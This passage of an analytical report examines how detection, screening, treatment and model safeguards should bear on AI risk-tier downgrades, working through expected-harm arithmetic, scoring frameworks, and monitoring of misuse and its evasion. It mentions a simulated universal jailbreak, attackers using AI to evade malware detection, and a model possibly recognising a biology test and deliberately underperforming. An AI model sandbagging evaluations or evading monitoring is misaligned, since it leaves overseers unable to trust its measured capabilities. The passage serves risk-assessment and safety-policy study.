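| What people notice | Examples | Main term |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for an attack | Account monitoring, screening of DNA orders | P, and N if it deters people |
| An attack in progress | Disease surveillance, intrusion detection | h |
| Who carried out the attack | Forensic investigation | N |

AI developers notice preparation mainly by watching how people use their models. The Frontier Model Forum describes abuse monitoring as a search for suspicious patterns over time, which can reveal someone working toward a weapon even if no single question triggers a filter. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Both monitoring and screening can allow someone to stop an attempt before it succeeds, which lowers P.

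Detection lowers P less when it comes late, because closing an account only takes away the help that the attacker still needs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used the company's Claude models to write guidance software for rockets. Before Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that work without Claude.

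Disease surveillance lowers h, while intrusion detection, which looks for signs of a break-in on a computer network, can lower either P or h. If defenders remove the intruder before any damage, the attack fails, and if they act later, they can only limit the harm. They may have little time to act. In one case that Anthropic reports, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so an alert the next morning would have been too late.

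Identifying the attacker can lower N, but it doesn't help people who have already been hurt. Police can arrest the attacker before another attempt, and the prospect of arrest may deter others, though not someone who wants the credit or expects to die. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US advisory group quoted by Homeland Security Newswire, says the ability to trace biological attacks has improved since the 2001 anthrax attacks but is still not fully ready for the next one. Anthropic says a cyberattack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible, because AI lets individuals run operations that used to need a skilled team.

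These differences affect whether to lower a threat's tier. Better forensics may make attacks rarer, but it doesn't make the worst plausible outcome less severe, and most frameworks base the tier on that outcome.

### An outbreak noticed on day 20 or day 40

As an invented example, suppose an attacker infects 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of patients. Cases double every four days until health authorities notice the outbreak, and then, to keep the arithmetic simple, they stop all further spread at once. The number of people infected by day t is:

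C(t) = 100 × 2^(t/4)

If the authorities notice on day 40, after ten doublings, there are 102,400 cases and 2,048 deaths. If they notice on day 20, there are 3,200 cases and 64 deaths. Noticing 20 days earlier prevents 97% of the deaths.

Now add a treatment that cuts the fatality rate from 2% to 0.4%:

| | Noticed on day 40 | Noticed on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 102,400 | 3,200 |
| Deaths without the treatment | 2,048 | 64 |
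| Deaths if every patient gets it in time | 410 | 13 |
| Deaths if nobody gets it before the outbreak is noticed | 614 | 19 |
| Deaths if there are only 10,000 courses | 1,888 | 13 |

With late detection, 410 people die even if every patient gets the treatment in time, more than six times as many as die with early detection and no treatment. Cutting fatality fivefold reduces deaths by about as much as detecting the outbreak nine days earlier.

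The figure of 410 is also too optimistic, because doctors can't treat a disease that nobody has noticed. If the disease kills 12 days after infection, 256 people are already dead by day 40, and even unlimited supplies from then on would only hold the total to 614. Late detection matters more when the stockpile is limited. With 10,000 courses, the treatment prevents 80% of deaths if the authorities notice the disease on day 20, but only 8% if they notice it on day 40. An assessor who scored treatability alone might record the 80% and miss how much it depends on the date of detection.

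Early detection and treatment together bring deaths below the 50-person cut-off in the California and New York laws, but neither measure is enough alone. Serious injuries among a few dozen survivors would still put the outbreak over the cut-off.

Detecting an outbreak early helps only if the authorities also act early. If they noticed it on day 20 but needed another 20 days to act, as many people would die as if they had noticed on day 40 and acted at once. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, describes how his team avoided this kind of delay in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the United States would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The team had already agreed that sustained human-to-human transmission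 would be the trigger for action. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and decided not to alert the president.

### NVIDIA's detectability score

At least one of the twelve policies that METR lists scores detectability explicitly. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the method used at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They measure risk by an event's likelihood, its severity and "its ability to be controlled or detected". For each hazard, the score is:

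Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors scores 0.5, 1 or 2. A hazard gets 0.5 for detectability if it is "easily detectable", 1 if it is "hard to detect" and 2 if it comes from "latent faults", which are defects that stay hidden until something goes wrong. The total runs from 1 to 64.

A hazard with a frequency of 2 and the maximum for everything else scores 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. If engineers make it easily detectable, the score falls to 2 × 4 × 2.5 = 20, a reduction of 38%. Better detection can reduce a score by at most 60%, far less than the 97% in the outbreak example, so the formula undervalues early detection when harm grows exponentially. It can also overvalue detection when harm is instantaneous and permanent, because noticing such an attack as it happens leaves no time to respond, yet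 the score falls by the same proportion as it would for a slow attack.

The term "latent faults" and the similar detection score that engineers use in failure analysis suit accidents better than attacks. Unlike a defect, an attacker tries to stay hidden and may change tactics after learning what defenders look for.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that could spread disinformation. Three controls, including a hidden watermark that makes the model's output easier to detect, reduce the risk from 49 to 5. The numbers seem to be illustrative, since no combination of the published scores multiplies to 49. NVIDIA also gives each model a separate risk category from 1 to 5, which decides how much oversight it needs. Typical mitigations are not supposed to lower that category, though restricting what the model can be used for may. Under this scheme, better detection would usually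 reduce the recorded residual risk without lowering the model's category.

### When monitoring finds nothing

A developer might argue for a downgrade on the grounds that it has caught nobody misusing its model. The strength of that argument depends on how good its monitoring is. If M people attempt misuse, and monitoring catches each of them independently with probability d, the chance that it catches nobody is:

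(1 − d)^M

Suppose ten people attempt the misuse in a year. If monitoring catches half of all attempts (d = 0.5), the chance of detecting none is about one in a thousand. If it catches a tenth (d = 0.1), the chance is 35%. A year with no detected cases is therefore strong evidence against ten attempts at the higher detection rate, but weak evidence at the lower one.

Even monitoring that flags most attackers can have a low d in practice, because investigators have to pick them out from everyone else it flags. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them are attackers. Monitoring that flags 90% of attackers and 1% of other users would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If investigators have time to review only 1,000 of those accounts, chosen at random, they will find about one of the ten attackers.

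Intent is hard to judge even after a careful review. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could serve either medicine or weapons. The company also published five case studies of possible biological misuse, without claiming that the researchers intended harm. In the two cases involving venoms and toxins, its classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons.

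Some researchers may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme in which most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. It also observes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated people, while more capable people can make their requests look beneficial. The cases a developer catches are therefore likely to under-represent the most capable attackers. Tests in which staff pose as attackers to measure d are useful evidence for a safety case, but they will also overstate d if the staff are easier to catch than real attackers.

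More detected cases don't necessarily mean more misuse. Anthropic knows of no other company that had published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons, so the number of public cases rose partly because one company looked and reported what it found. A rule that lowered a tier after a year without cases would reward developers for looking less. It could also make a mistaken downgrade appear right, because if the lower tier requires less monitoring, d falls and the developer finds fewer cases.

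Outsiders often can't tell how good the monitoring is. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, finds "limited visibility" into how AI companies monitor and respond to signs of biological risk. It also finds that evaluations cover trusted-access programmes less consistently, although these may materially change how risky a model is. It recommends, among other things, reporting how well safeguards perform against biological misuse and setting up an incident-reporting process. Without that information, a regulator has little basis for interpreting a developer's statement that it has found no misuse.

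### Attackers who use AI to hide

AI can also make detection less effective over time. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI to monitor whether security products had detected its malware, and to rework it when they had. New detection methods used to slow such groups down because people had to rebuild the tools by hand. Anthropic says capable attackers can now, at least in theory, recover faster than defenders can respond. In another case, Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that served virologists in unsupported countries, and the operator regained access within days.

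Defenders have AI too. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the startup Radical Numerics claims its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens. The Commission on Biodefense expects AI to help investigators trace attacks, but also warns that it could design biological agents that existing methods can't trace. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A detection rate measured a year ago may therefore be too high or too low today, and a developer that bases a downgrade on such a rate should say when it was measured and repeat the test.

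### Current coverage of screening and surveillance

The United States has strengthened its rules on synthetic DNA, but they don't yet apply to every buyer. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a White House policy issued on November 5, 2026 takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the suppliers and their screening systems, whereas the previous policy relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Violations can make a buyer ineligible for federal funding for up to five years.

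The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a serious limit for AI tiers, because the novices in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds may not have a federal grant. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but NTI says those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers and combine two existing bills. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, called for a legal requirement in an open letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Panjabi wrote in October that the Senate bill had not advanced since January.

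Foreign suppliers are another gap. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She argues that US rules could spread screening further without a treaty if they required foreign companies to screen to sell to American customers.

The clearest published numbers are the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Sentinel Bio hopes that more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of providers will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to companies that screen, meeting both targets at their minimum would mean that about 72% of all providers could catch a dangerous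 order. Because these are goals rather than current results, a developer cannot use them to justify a lower tier now.

Screening also gives AI developers only part of the information they need. A supplier could catch a dangerous order without learning that AI had helped design the sequence, so the developer would never learn that its model had contributed. Panjabi recommends watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems to provide this information.

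For disease surveillance, the most useful figure would be the number of days between the first infections and an effective response, since each extra four days doubled the toll in the outbreak example. Panjabi's account of the Cambodian cases shows that officials could quickly check a known virus against hospital records, but not how long an unfamiliar disease might spread before anyone tested for it. Doctors may also notice an outbreak without realising that it is an attack. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release could be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak if the disease already circulates. Hospitals could still treat the patients, so h might fall as planned, but the police would have no reason to look for the attacker.

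## Combining the criteria into a tier

Severity, treatability and detectability could each suggest a different tier, since a disease might be lethal, curable and hard to notice in time. An assessor needs a rule for combining them into one tier, and that rule determines how a better defence affects the tier. The main options are pass-or-fail tests, multiplied scores and estimates of expected harm.

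### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI tracks a capability when the risk it creates meets five criteria. The company does not explain how a risk might later stop meeting them, but its wording allows for the changes in the last column.

| Criterion | What it requires | What could make a tracked threat fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Defences block every known path |
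| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | The tests stop being informative |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that reaches the cut-off for severe harm | Defences keep the worst plausible case below the cut-off |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools cannot produce without frontier AI | Other tools catch up, if OpenAI updates its baseline |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly remedy | The harm is slow and a feasible remedy appears |

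A threat that fails one criterion comes off the list, no matter how many people it could kill.

Under this rule, a threat keeps all its safeguards as defences improve, until the expected harm falls below the threshold and the threat comes off the list. Suppose assessors read "thousands" of deaths as at least 2,000, and growing vaccine supplies cut the worst plausible toll of an attack from 50,000 to 10,000 and then to 2,500. The threat stays on the list with all its safeguards. A further fall to 1,900 removes it, although that last step accounts for only 600 of the 48,100 deaths the vaccine would prevent.

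Requiring all five criteria also makes it easy to drop a threat by mistake. If a threat meets every criterion, and an assessor has an independent 90% chance of judging each one correctly, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that the assessor will wrongly drop it. The opposite mistake is much less likely. If a threat fails exactly one criterion, the assessor will track it only by getting that criterion wrong and the other four right, which has a probability of about 7% (0.1 × 0.9⁴).

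The "measurable" criterion differs from the others because it depends more on the assessor's tools than on the danger. Anterola and colleagues report that models have saturated one set of written questions about biological threats, scoring so well that the questions no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. If nobody could write a harder test, the threat might fail this criterion because the models had become too good for the existing tests to measure.

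Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that someone can name and measure. He thinks defending only against moves one can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially against highly autonomous AI. The previous version had a category for "unknown unknowns". Under the new one, OpenAI would revise the framework once someone had identified the danger.

One could reply that OpenAI's Research Categories exist for this purpose. An internal safety group reviews the research on them, and some already affect safeguards. For example, one potential response OpenAI lists for its long-range autonomy category is an extra report on misalignment safeguards for any model with a High or Critical capability in a tracked category.

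This answers the objection for dangers that OpenAI has recognised but cannot yet measure. It doesn't help with dangers that nobody has identified, or with those that OpenAI leaves off both lists, such as persuasion, which it handles through usage rules and misuse investigations. thezvi would also like Research Categories to have High and Critical thresholds, with cautious qualitative judgements until better tests exist. That seems right, especially for downgrades. A developer that loses the ability to measure a threat has less reason to relax, so it should keep monitoring threats that fail the "measurable" criterion, though its methods may differ.

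The criteria date from April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but has since promised to revise it.

### Multiplied scores

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to rank the ways in which a product or process could go wrong. In its traditional form, they rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means that it is very hard to detect. They then multiply the ratings into a risk priority number:

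RPN = S × O × D

A failure that could kill people but is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A moderate failure that is fairly common and fairly hard to detect might score 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. A team working down from the highest score would deal with the moderate failure first.

Unlike a pass-or-fail result, the product of the ratings changes with every improvement. If better monitoring cuts the detection rating of a lethal failure from 8 to 2, its score falls from 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 to 40. But the failure still kills just as many people when monitoring misses it, and the score no longer shows how severe it is.

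The arithmetic is also doubtful, because the ratings are ranks, not quantities. Suppose an occurrence rating of 5 means one failure in 2,000 and a rating of 4 means one in 10,000. Moving from 5 to 4 makes the failure 80% less frequent but reduces the score by only 20%.

In 2019 two car-industry bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three ratings with a table. They objected that the product weights the ratings equally and can give very different problems the same number. Both 10 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4 × 5 come to 60, for instance, which leaves a team unsure what to fix first. Engineers use the table to look up a high, medium or low "action priority" for each combination of ratings. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection.

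The table makes it harder for good detection to offset high severity, but a failure with the top severity rating can still get a low priority if the team considers it rare enough. That works for car parts because manufacturers have failure records. For a misuse threat with no record of past attacks, the occurrence rating is a guess, and an optimistic guess could give a catastrophic threat a low priority.

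Software security has tried a more direct discount for remedies. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, users could multiply a flaw's base score by a "remediation level" factor, which was 1 if no fix existed, 0.97 for a workaround and 0.95 for an official fix. With nothing else changed, an official fix lowered a score of 9.8 to 9.31, which the rules rounded up to 9.4. Since the "critical" band starts at 9.0, an official fix could move a critical flaw down to "high" only if its base score was 9.3 or less.

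A patch lowered a flaw's score by only 5%, so it could hardly make a dangerous flaw look minor. But that reduction was wrong for almost everyone, because owners who had installed the patch no longer faced any risk from the flaw and those who hadn't were still exposed.

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the factor among the retired metrics without giving a reason. The security company Hive Pro (2023) defends the removal, arguing that the availability of a fix does not accurately reflect the threat. But it says that a fix does change the overall risk, so the factor belonged with the environmental metrics, which users adjust for their own systems.

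That fits the way CVSS splits scoring between producers and users. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, producers deliberately assume the worst about where people run the software when they set the base score, and users then adjust it for real threats and local conditions. Version 4.0 also has optional labels for matters such as recovery and response effort that don't affect the final score.

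An AI developer could copy this arrangement by publishing a worst-case severity and reporting treatability beside it. Lowering the severity by a single fixed amount when treatment is available would repeat the mistake in version 3.1, because access to treatment differs between countries.

### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Estimating expected harm in real units, such as dollars or deaths per year, avoids arbitrary ratings. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach wherever the evidence allows. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate because it has established methods and incident reporting, and because minor harms from AI will probably appear before major ones.

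Anterola and colleagues attempted such an estimate in July 2026. They divided cybercrime into ten attack routes, from password theft to the strategic compromise of a whole country's systems, and assigned the routes to five levels of attacker skill. For each route, they calculated the harm that AI adds in a year:

Added harm = q × N₀ × P × h

N₀ is the number of attempts per year without AI, and q is the extra attempts that AI makes possible, as a fraction of N₀. P and h have the same meanings as before, but P applies only to the extra attempts. For ransomware against large companies, the assumptions are 50,000 attempts a year, 10% more with AI, a 60% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which gives $12 billion of extra harm a year. The total for all ten routes is $67.9 billion for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it through a public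 API (an online connection to the developer's servers).

They then multiply the harm on each route by a factor for how the developer releases the model:

| Release condition | Multiplier, relative to a public API | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for trusted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
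| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for trusted access varies most. It is 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, who rarely pass identity checks, and 0.09 for state-level groups, who can pose as legitimate customers.

The paper compares these totals with $1 billion a year, a rough reference figure taken from the state laws. The laws apply that figure to single incidents, whereas most of the total here comes from many small attacks.

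Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They adjusted the figures for the ten routes to add up to the $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime, and they cite no measurements for the release multipliers. Their 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from a simulated network, where the model completed six of ten attempts. Multiplying their estimates for the separate stages of such an attack gives 8.4%. Using 8.4% instead of 60% would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

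The formula also leaves out any help AI gives existing attackers. If AI raised their success rate in the same ransomware attacks from 50% to 60%, that alone would add $20 billion. The paper states only one result firmly, which is that public API access exceeds the $1 billion reference across the whole range of estimates for existing cybercrime.

A maturing defence lowers the estimate in proportion to the harm it prevents. About 73% of the total comes from the routes that need the least skill, where the paper suggests that defensive AI is most mature. If defences halved the harm on those routes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they eliminated it, about $18 billion would remain. Neither improvement would bring the total for public access near $1 billion, which would require a 98.5% cut, so an assessor can recognise the progress without having to lower the tier.

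Adding up the harm from all routes can still give too little weight to a catastrophic one. The worst attack in the model, a strategic compromise of national systems, causes $10 billion of harm. But the paper assumes only 12 attempts a year without AI, 2% more with it, and a success rate of one in a thousand for the extra attempts. The expected added harm is $2.4 million a year, which rounds to zero in the paper's results. Even if the success rate were a hundred times higher, this route would account for less than 0.4% of the total. Eliminating AI-assisted password theft would cut the total by 28% without making the worst attack any less likely.

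One way to prevent this is to set separate limits for different sizes of harm. In a risk matrix from Caputo and colleagues, the highest acceptable chance might lie between 85% and 95% for a fairly insignificant harm, and between 1% and 5% for a serious one. Better protection against password theft would then not change the limit for serious attacks.

Anterola and colleagues don't base their proposed threshold on the dollar estimate either. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate above zero, allowing for statistical error and using a fixed computing budget. They say they would keep this threshold even if the harm estimates changed. Errors in the estimates therefore don't affect the threshold, but like OpenAI's High threshold for biology, it also doesn't change when defences outside the model improve.

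### Why there is no figure for biology

The same paper applies the method to biological weapons but stops before producing a number. In cybersecurity, analysts can compare estimates of N, P and h with breach reports and other records. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a whole attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical, so there is no data to correct a wrong estimate.

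Anterola and colleagues therefore concentrate on P. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each stage. Suppose instead that an attack had only three stages, and that an attacker had a 50% chance of getting the necessary information and a 10% chance of completing each of two practical stages. P would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%. An AI model that supplied all the information perfectly would raise P to 1%. To raise it further, the model would have to help with the practical stages.

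The evidence is weakest for those practical stages. No existing test covers the whole chain, still separates strong models from weak ones, and has independent validation. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the chain, but outsiders can't repeat them. Participants' plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but testers judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the scores had no confidence intervals, so the changes may be noise. A model might also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

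If experts supplied estimates for each stage, Anterola and colleagues would want a threshold that applies when simulations put the increase in P above a preset multiple, such as two, at the 90th percentile, and the increase comes from the stages that hold attackers back today. They also warn that those practical barriers are weakening as AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation improve.

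Even without reliable numbers, the structure shows how a defence can look better than it is. A measure that makes one stage 90% less likely to succeed makes the whole attack 90% less likely to succeed, but only if attackers have no other way to complete that stage. Suppose they have two independent ways, each with a 20% chance of success. Their chance of completing the stage is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If a new defence cuts one of them to 2%, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.8 = 21.6%, a reduction of only 40%. A developer that claimed the full 90% reduction would lower the tier too soon.

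For risks that nobody can estimate numerically, Caputo and colleagues recommend basing tiers on a set of representative scenarios, with capability tests as the fallback. A biological tier defined this way could list which attacks a given defence would stop, and could keep the threat in the higher tier while any catastrophic scenario remained plausible. The tier would still drop suddenly, as it does with a pass-or-fail test, but only after the developer had dealt with every scenario.

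They also propose safety buffers, which keep measurement error from moving borderline cases into a lower tier. The buffer should be larger when measurements are less certain and when the risk is more severe. If the boundary is $1 billion a year and the true figure could be three times the estimate, a threat would move down only once its estimate fell below about $333 million. In the cyber example, trusted access would just qualify at $320 million. But nobody has measured the release multipliers, so a threefold margin is probably too small. For biological attacks, nobody knows how large the error is, so a developer has no sound basis for choosing a numerical buffer.

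## Which mitigations justify a downgrade

Whichever rule combines the criteria, a developer that wants to lower a tier because defences have improved needs an argument like this:

1. Risk tiers exist to keep expected harm below some limit.
2. Defences have brought the harm from this threat below the limit.
3. Those defences will hold.
4. Restrictions on AI models are costly.
5. The developer should therefore lower the tier.

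The argument has a gap even if the first four statements are true. The harm may be below the limit only because of the restrictions the developer wants to remove. The decision should rest on how much harm there would be after the downgrade, which depends on which defences are keeping the harm below the limit now.

### What tiers are for

A tier has much the same purpose in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) as it does in the argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper defends the claim that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, keeps expected large-scale harm below a threshold. To make this case, the developer first has to turn its qualitative risk levels into numbers.

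OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no such number, so whether harm is below OpenAI's limit is a matter of judgement. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

A risk tier can also require a developer to help strengthen public defences. OpenAI commits to contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefence at the High level for cybersecurity, and to pandemic preparedness at the Critical level for biology. If it lowered a tier because public defences had improved, it could also drop its commitment to support them. It could avoid this by keeping that commitment when it relaxes the tier's other requirements.

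### Why a classifier cannot justify its own removal

Suppose hardly anyone gets dangerous help from a model because a classifier blocks the requests. The low risk is a reason to keep the classifier, because the risk returns if the developer lowers the tier and switches the classifier off.

The model that Clymer and colleagues use to estimate risk makes this explicit:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts and D is the damage per successful attempt. p(t) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The integral is the average chance of success, so the formula is equivalent to E[H] = N × P × h, with P calculated from the attackers' patience.

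Model safeguards slow attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 requests and can send two a day. Without safeguards, this takes 10 days. If getting around the safeguards adds a day for each request, it takes 30 days. An attacker who gives up after 15 days would then get only halfway, but could finish if the developer later removed the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues count societal defences in a different part of the formula, as lowering either the harm from a successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds, whether or not the attacker has help from AI. Both reductions remain if the developer removes its own safeguards.

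The paper also simulates a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With the example settings, risk takes three months to pass the limit, longer than the one month the developer allows itself to respond. A downgrade that removes the safeguards would help attackers in the same way, but the developer would not be trying to reverse it. The timing is only illustrative, since the paper describes its simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

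Much of what developers do now applies only to their own models. The measures OpenAI described in November 2026 are model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. None of them would protect against an attacker who used another company's model.

If a developer lowered the tier but promised to keep its classifier, the risk would stay low while the classifier remained in place. But the framework would no longer require the classifier, so the developer could later drop it without reconsidering the threat. Better model safeguards can justify a smaller change than a downgrade. If an improved classifier makes some identity checks redundant, the developer can drop those checks and leave the threat in its tier, so that the classifier is still required.

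### Defences that work whichever model the attacker uses

A vaccine protects people whether the attacker used a guarded model, an unguarded one or no AI at all, and a software patch does the same for the machines that have it. Societal defences can therefore support a downgrade in a way that model safeguards can't.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, draw a similar line. They describe five steps that lead to harm: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. "Capability-modifying" interventions act on the first two steps, and include both refusals and restricted access. "Adaptation" acts on the other three. The paper's examples for attacks on critical infrastructure fit the terms of the expected-harm formula fairly well:

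| Type of adaptation | What it reduces | Main term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | N | International agreements that help bring attackers to justice |
| Defence | Initial harm | P | Networks for sharing information about threats |
| Remedy | Wider impact | h | Spare capacity and plans for rapid repair |

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from "a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". A downgrade raises the level of diffusion, so a country that has adapted well to a few hundred vetted users having a capability may still be unprepared for everybody having it.

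The companion essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly. But the essay also credits speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, so abolishing speed limits because deaths had fallen would remove one of the causes of the decline.

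Developers can also mistakenly count a societal defence that is needed but does not yet exist. OpenAI found that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and also said that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". thezvi accepts that persuasion needs a societal response, but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". The objection is right on this point, because a defence that nobody has built yet does not lower N, P or h.

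### Expected harm after the safeguards go

Suppose a threat leads to 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people. Expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. These figures apply while developers restrict the dangerous capability. Better vaccines and hospitals then cut the deaths from a successful attack by 80%, to 1,000, so expected harm falls to 200 deaths a year.

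Lowering the tier would leave expected harm higher than before the defences improved, even though the threat seems ready for a downgrade under a limit of 500 deaths a year. Once the developer removes its safeguards, AI help triples the number of attempts and doubles their chance of success. Expected harm then becomes 30 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 1,200 deaths a year.

| Expected deaths per year | With model safeguards | Without model safeguards |
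|---|---|---|
| Before the defences improved | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| After the defences improved | 200 | 1,200 |

The defences prevent 80% of the deaths in both columns. The developer mistakenly compared the limit with 200 deaths, when the downgrade would produce 1,200.

A defence that lowers h has to make up for the rise in both N and P. If removing the safeguards multiplies attempts by k and the chance of success by m, expected harm stays at or below its original level only if the defence cuts h by at least:

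1 − 1/(k × m)

Here k is 3 and m is 2, so the defence must prevent at least 83% of the deaths from each successful attack just to return to 1,000 a year. To meet the limit of 500, it must prevent about 92%.

The result depends heavily on the number of attempts, which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed in their model. In this example, keeping that number fixed would give 10 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 400 deaths a year after the downgrade, and the threat would appear to meet the limit. They say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. For a downgrade, that means using the number of people who might try once the model is open to them, which is probably higher than the number trying now.

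### What restrictions cost

The argument depends on restrictions having drawbacks, because low risk alone is no reason to change anything. If safeguards had no drawbacks, a developer could keep them forever.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a "Use-Misuse Tradeoff", in which blunt restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Filtering virology out of a model might hinder bioterrorists, but it also makes it harder for students to learn and for scientists to fight disease. Safeguards also cost money to run, and Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

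Some mitigations have political drawbacks. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that security worries are gradually shifting control over AI towards the US government, especially its intelligence agencies. Each restriction may address a real danger, but together they could concentrate power and leave the public unable to challenge decisions about access. Leicht would accept much more misuse in exchange for wider access to frontier AI, and expects malicious people to get capable models eventually.

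These drawbacks matter most when a defence has reduced the benefit of a restriction. In the example, model safeguards prevented 5,000 deaths a year before the defences improved and 1,000 afterwards. A society that considered the safeguards worthwhile at 5,000 might reasonably reject them at 1,000. But it should say that it is accepting 1,200 deaths a year because it finds the restrictions too burdensome, and it could not claim that the threat had fallen below a limit of 500.

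A heavy burden on legitimate users may also be a reason to target restrictions better. If a classifier blocks virologists, exempting vetted virologists removes much of that burden without opening the model to everyone. A developer should compare the downgrade with that option as well as with its current safeguards.

### The adaptation buffer

A restriction tends to become more burdensome as the capability spreads. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time, so a rule meant to contain a fixed capability has to cover more and more people. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

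In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes between "frontier targets", such as the most powerful model at any time, and "fixed-capability targets", such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Only a few companies can build the most powerful models, so governments can keep watching them. A fixed capability may need a world-class computing cluster at first but run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

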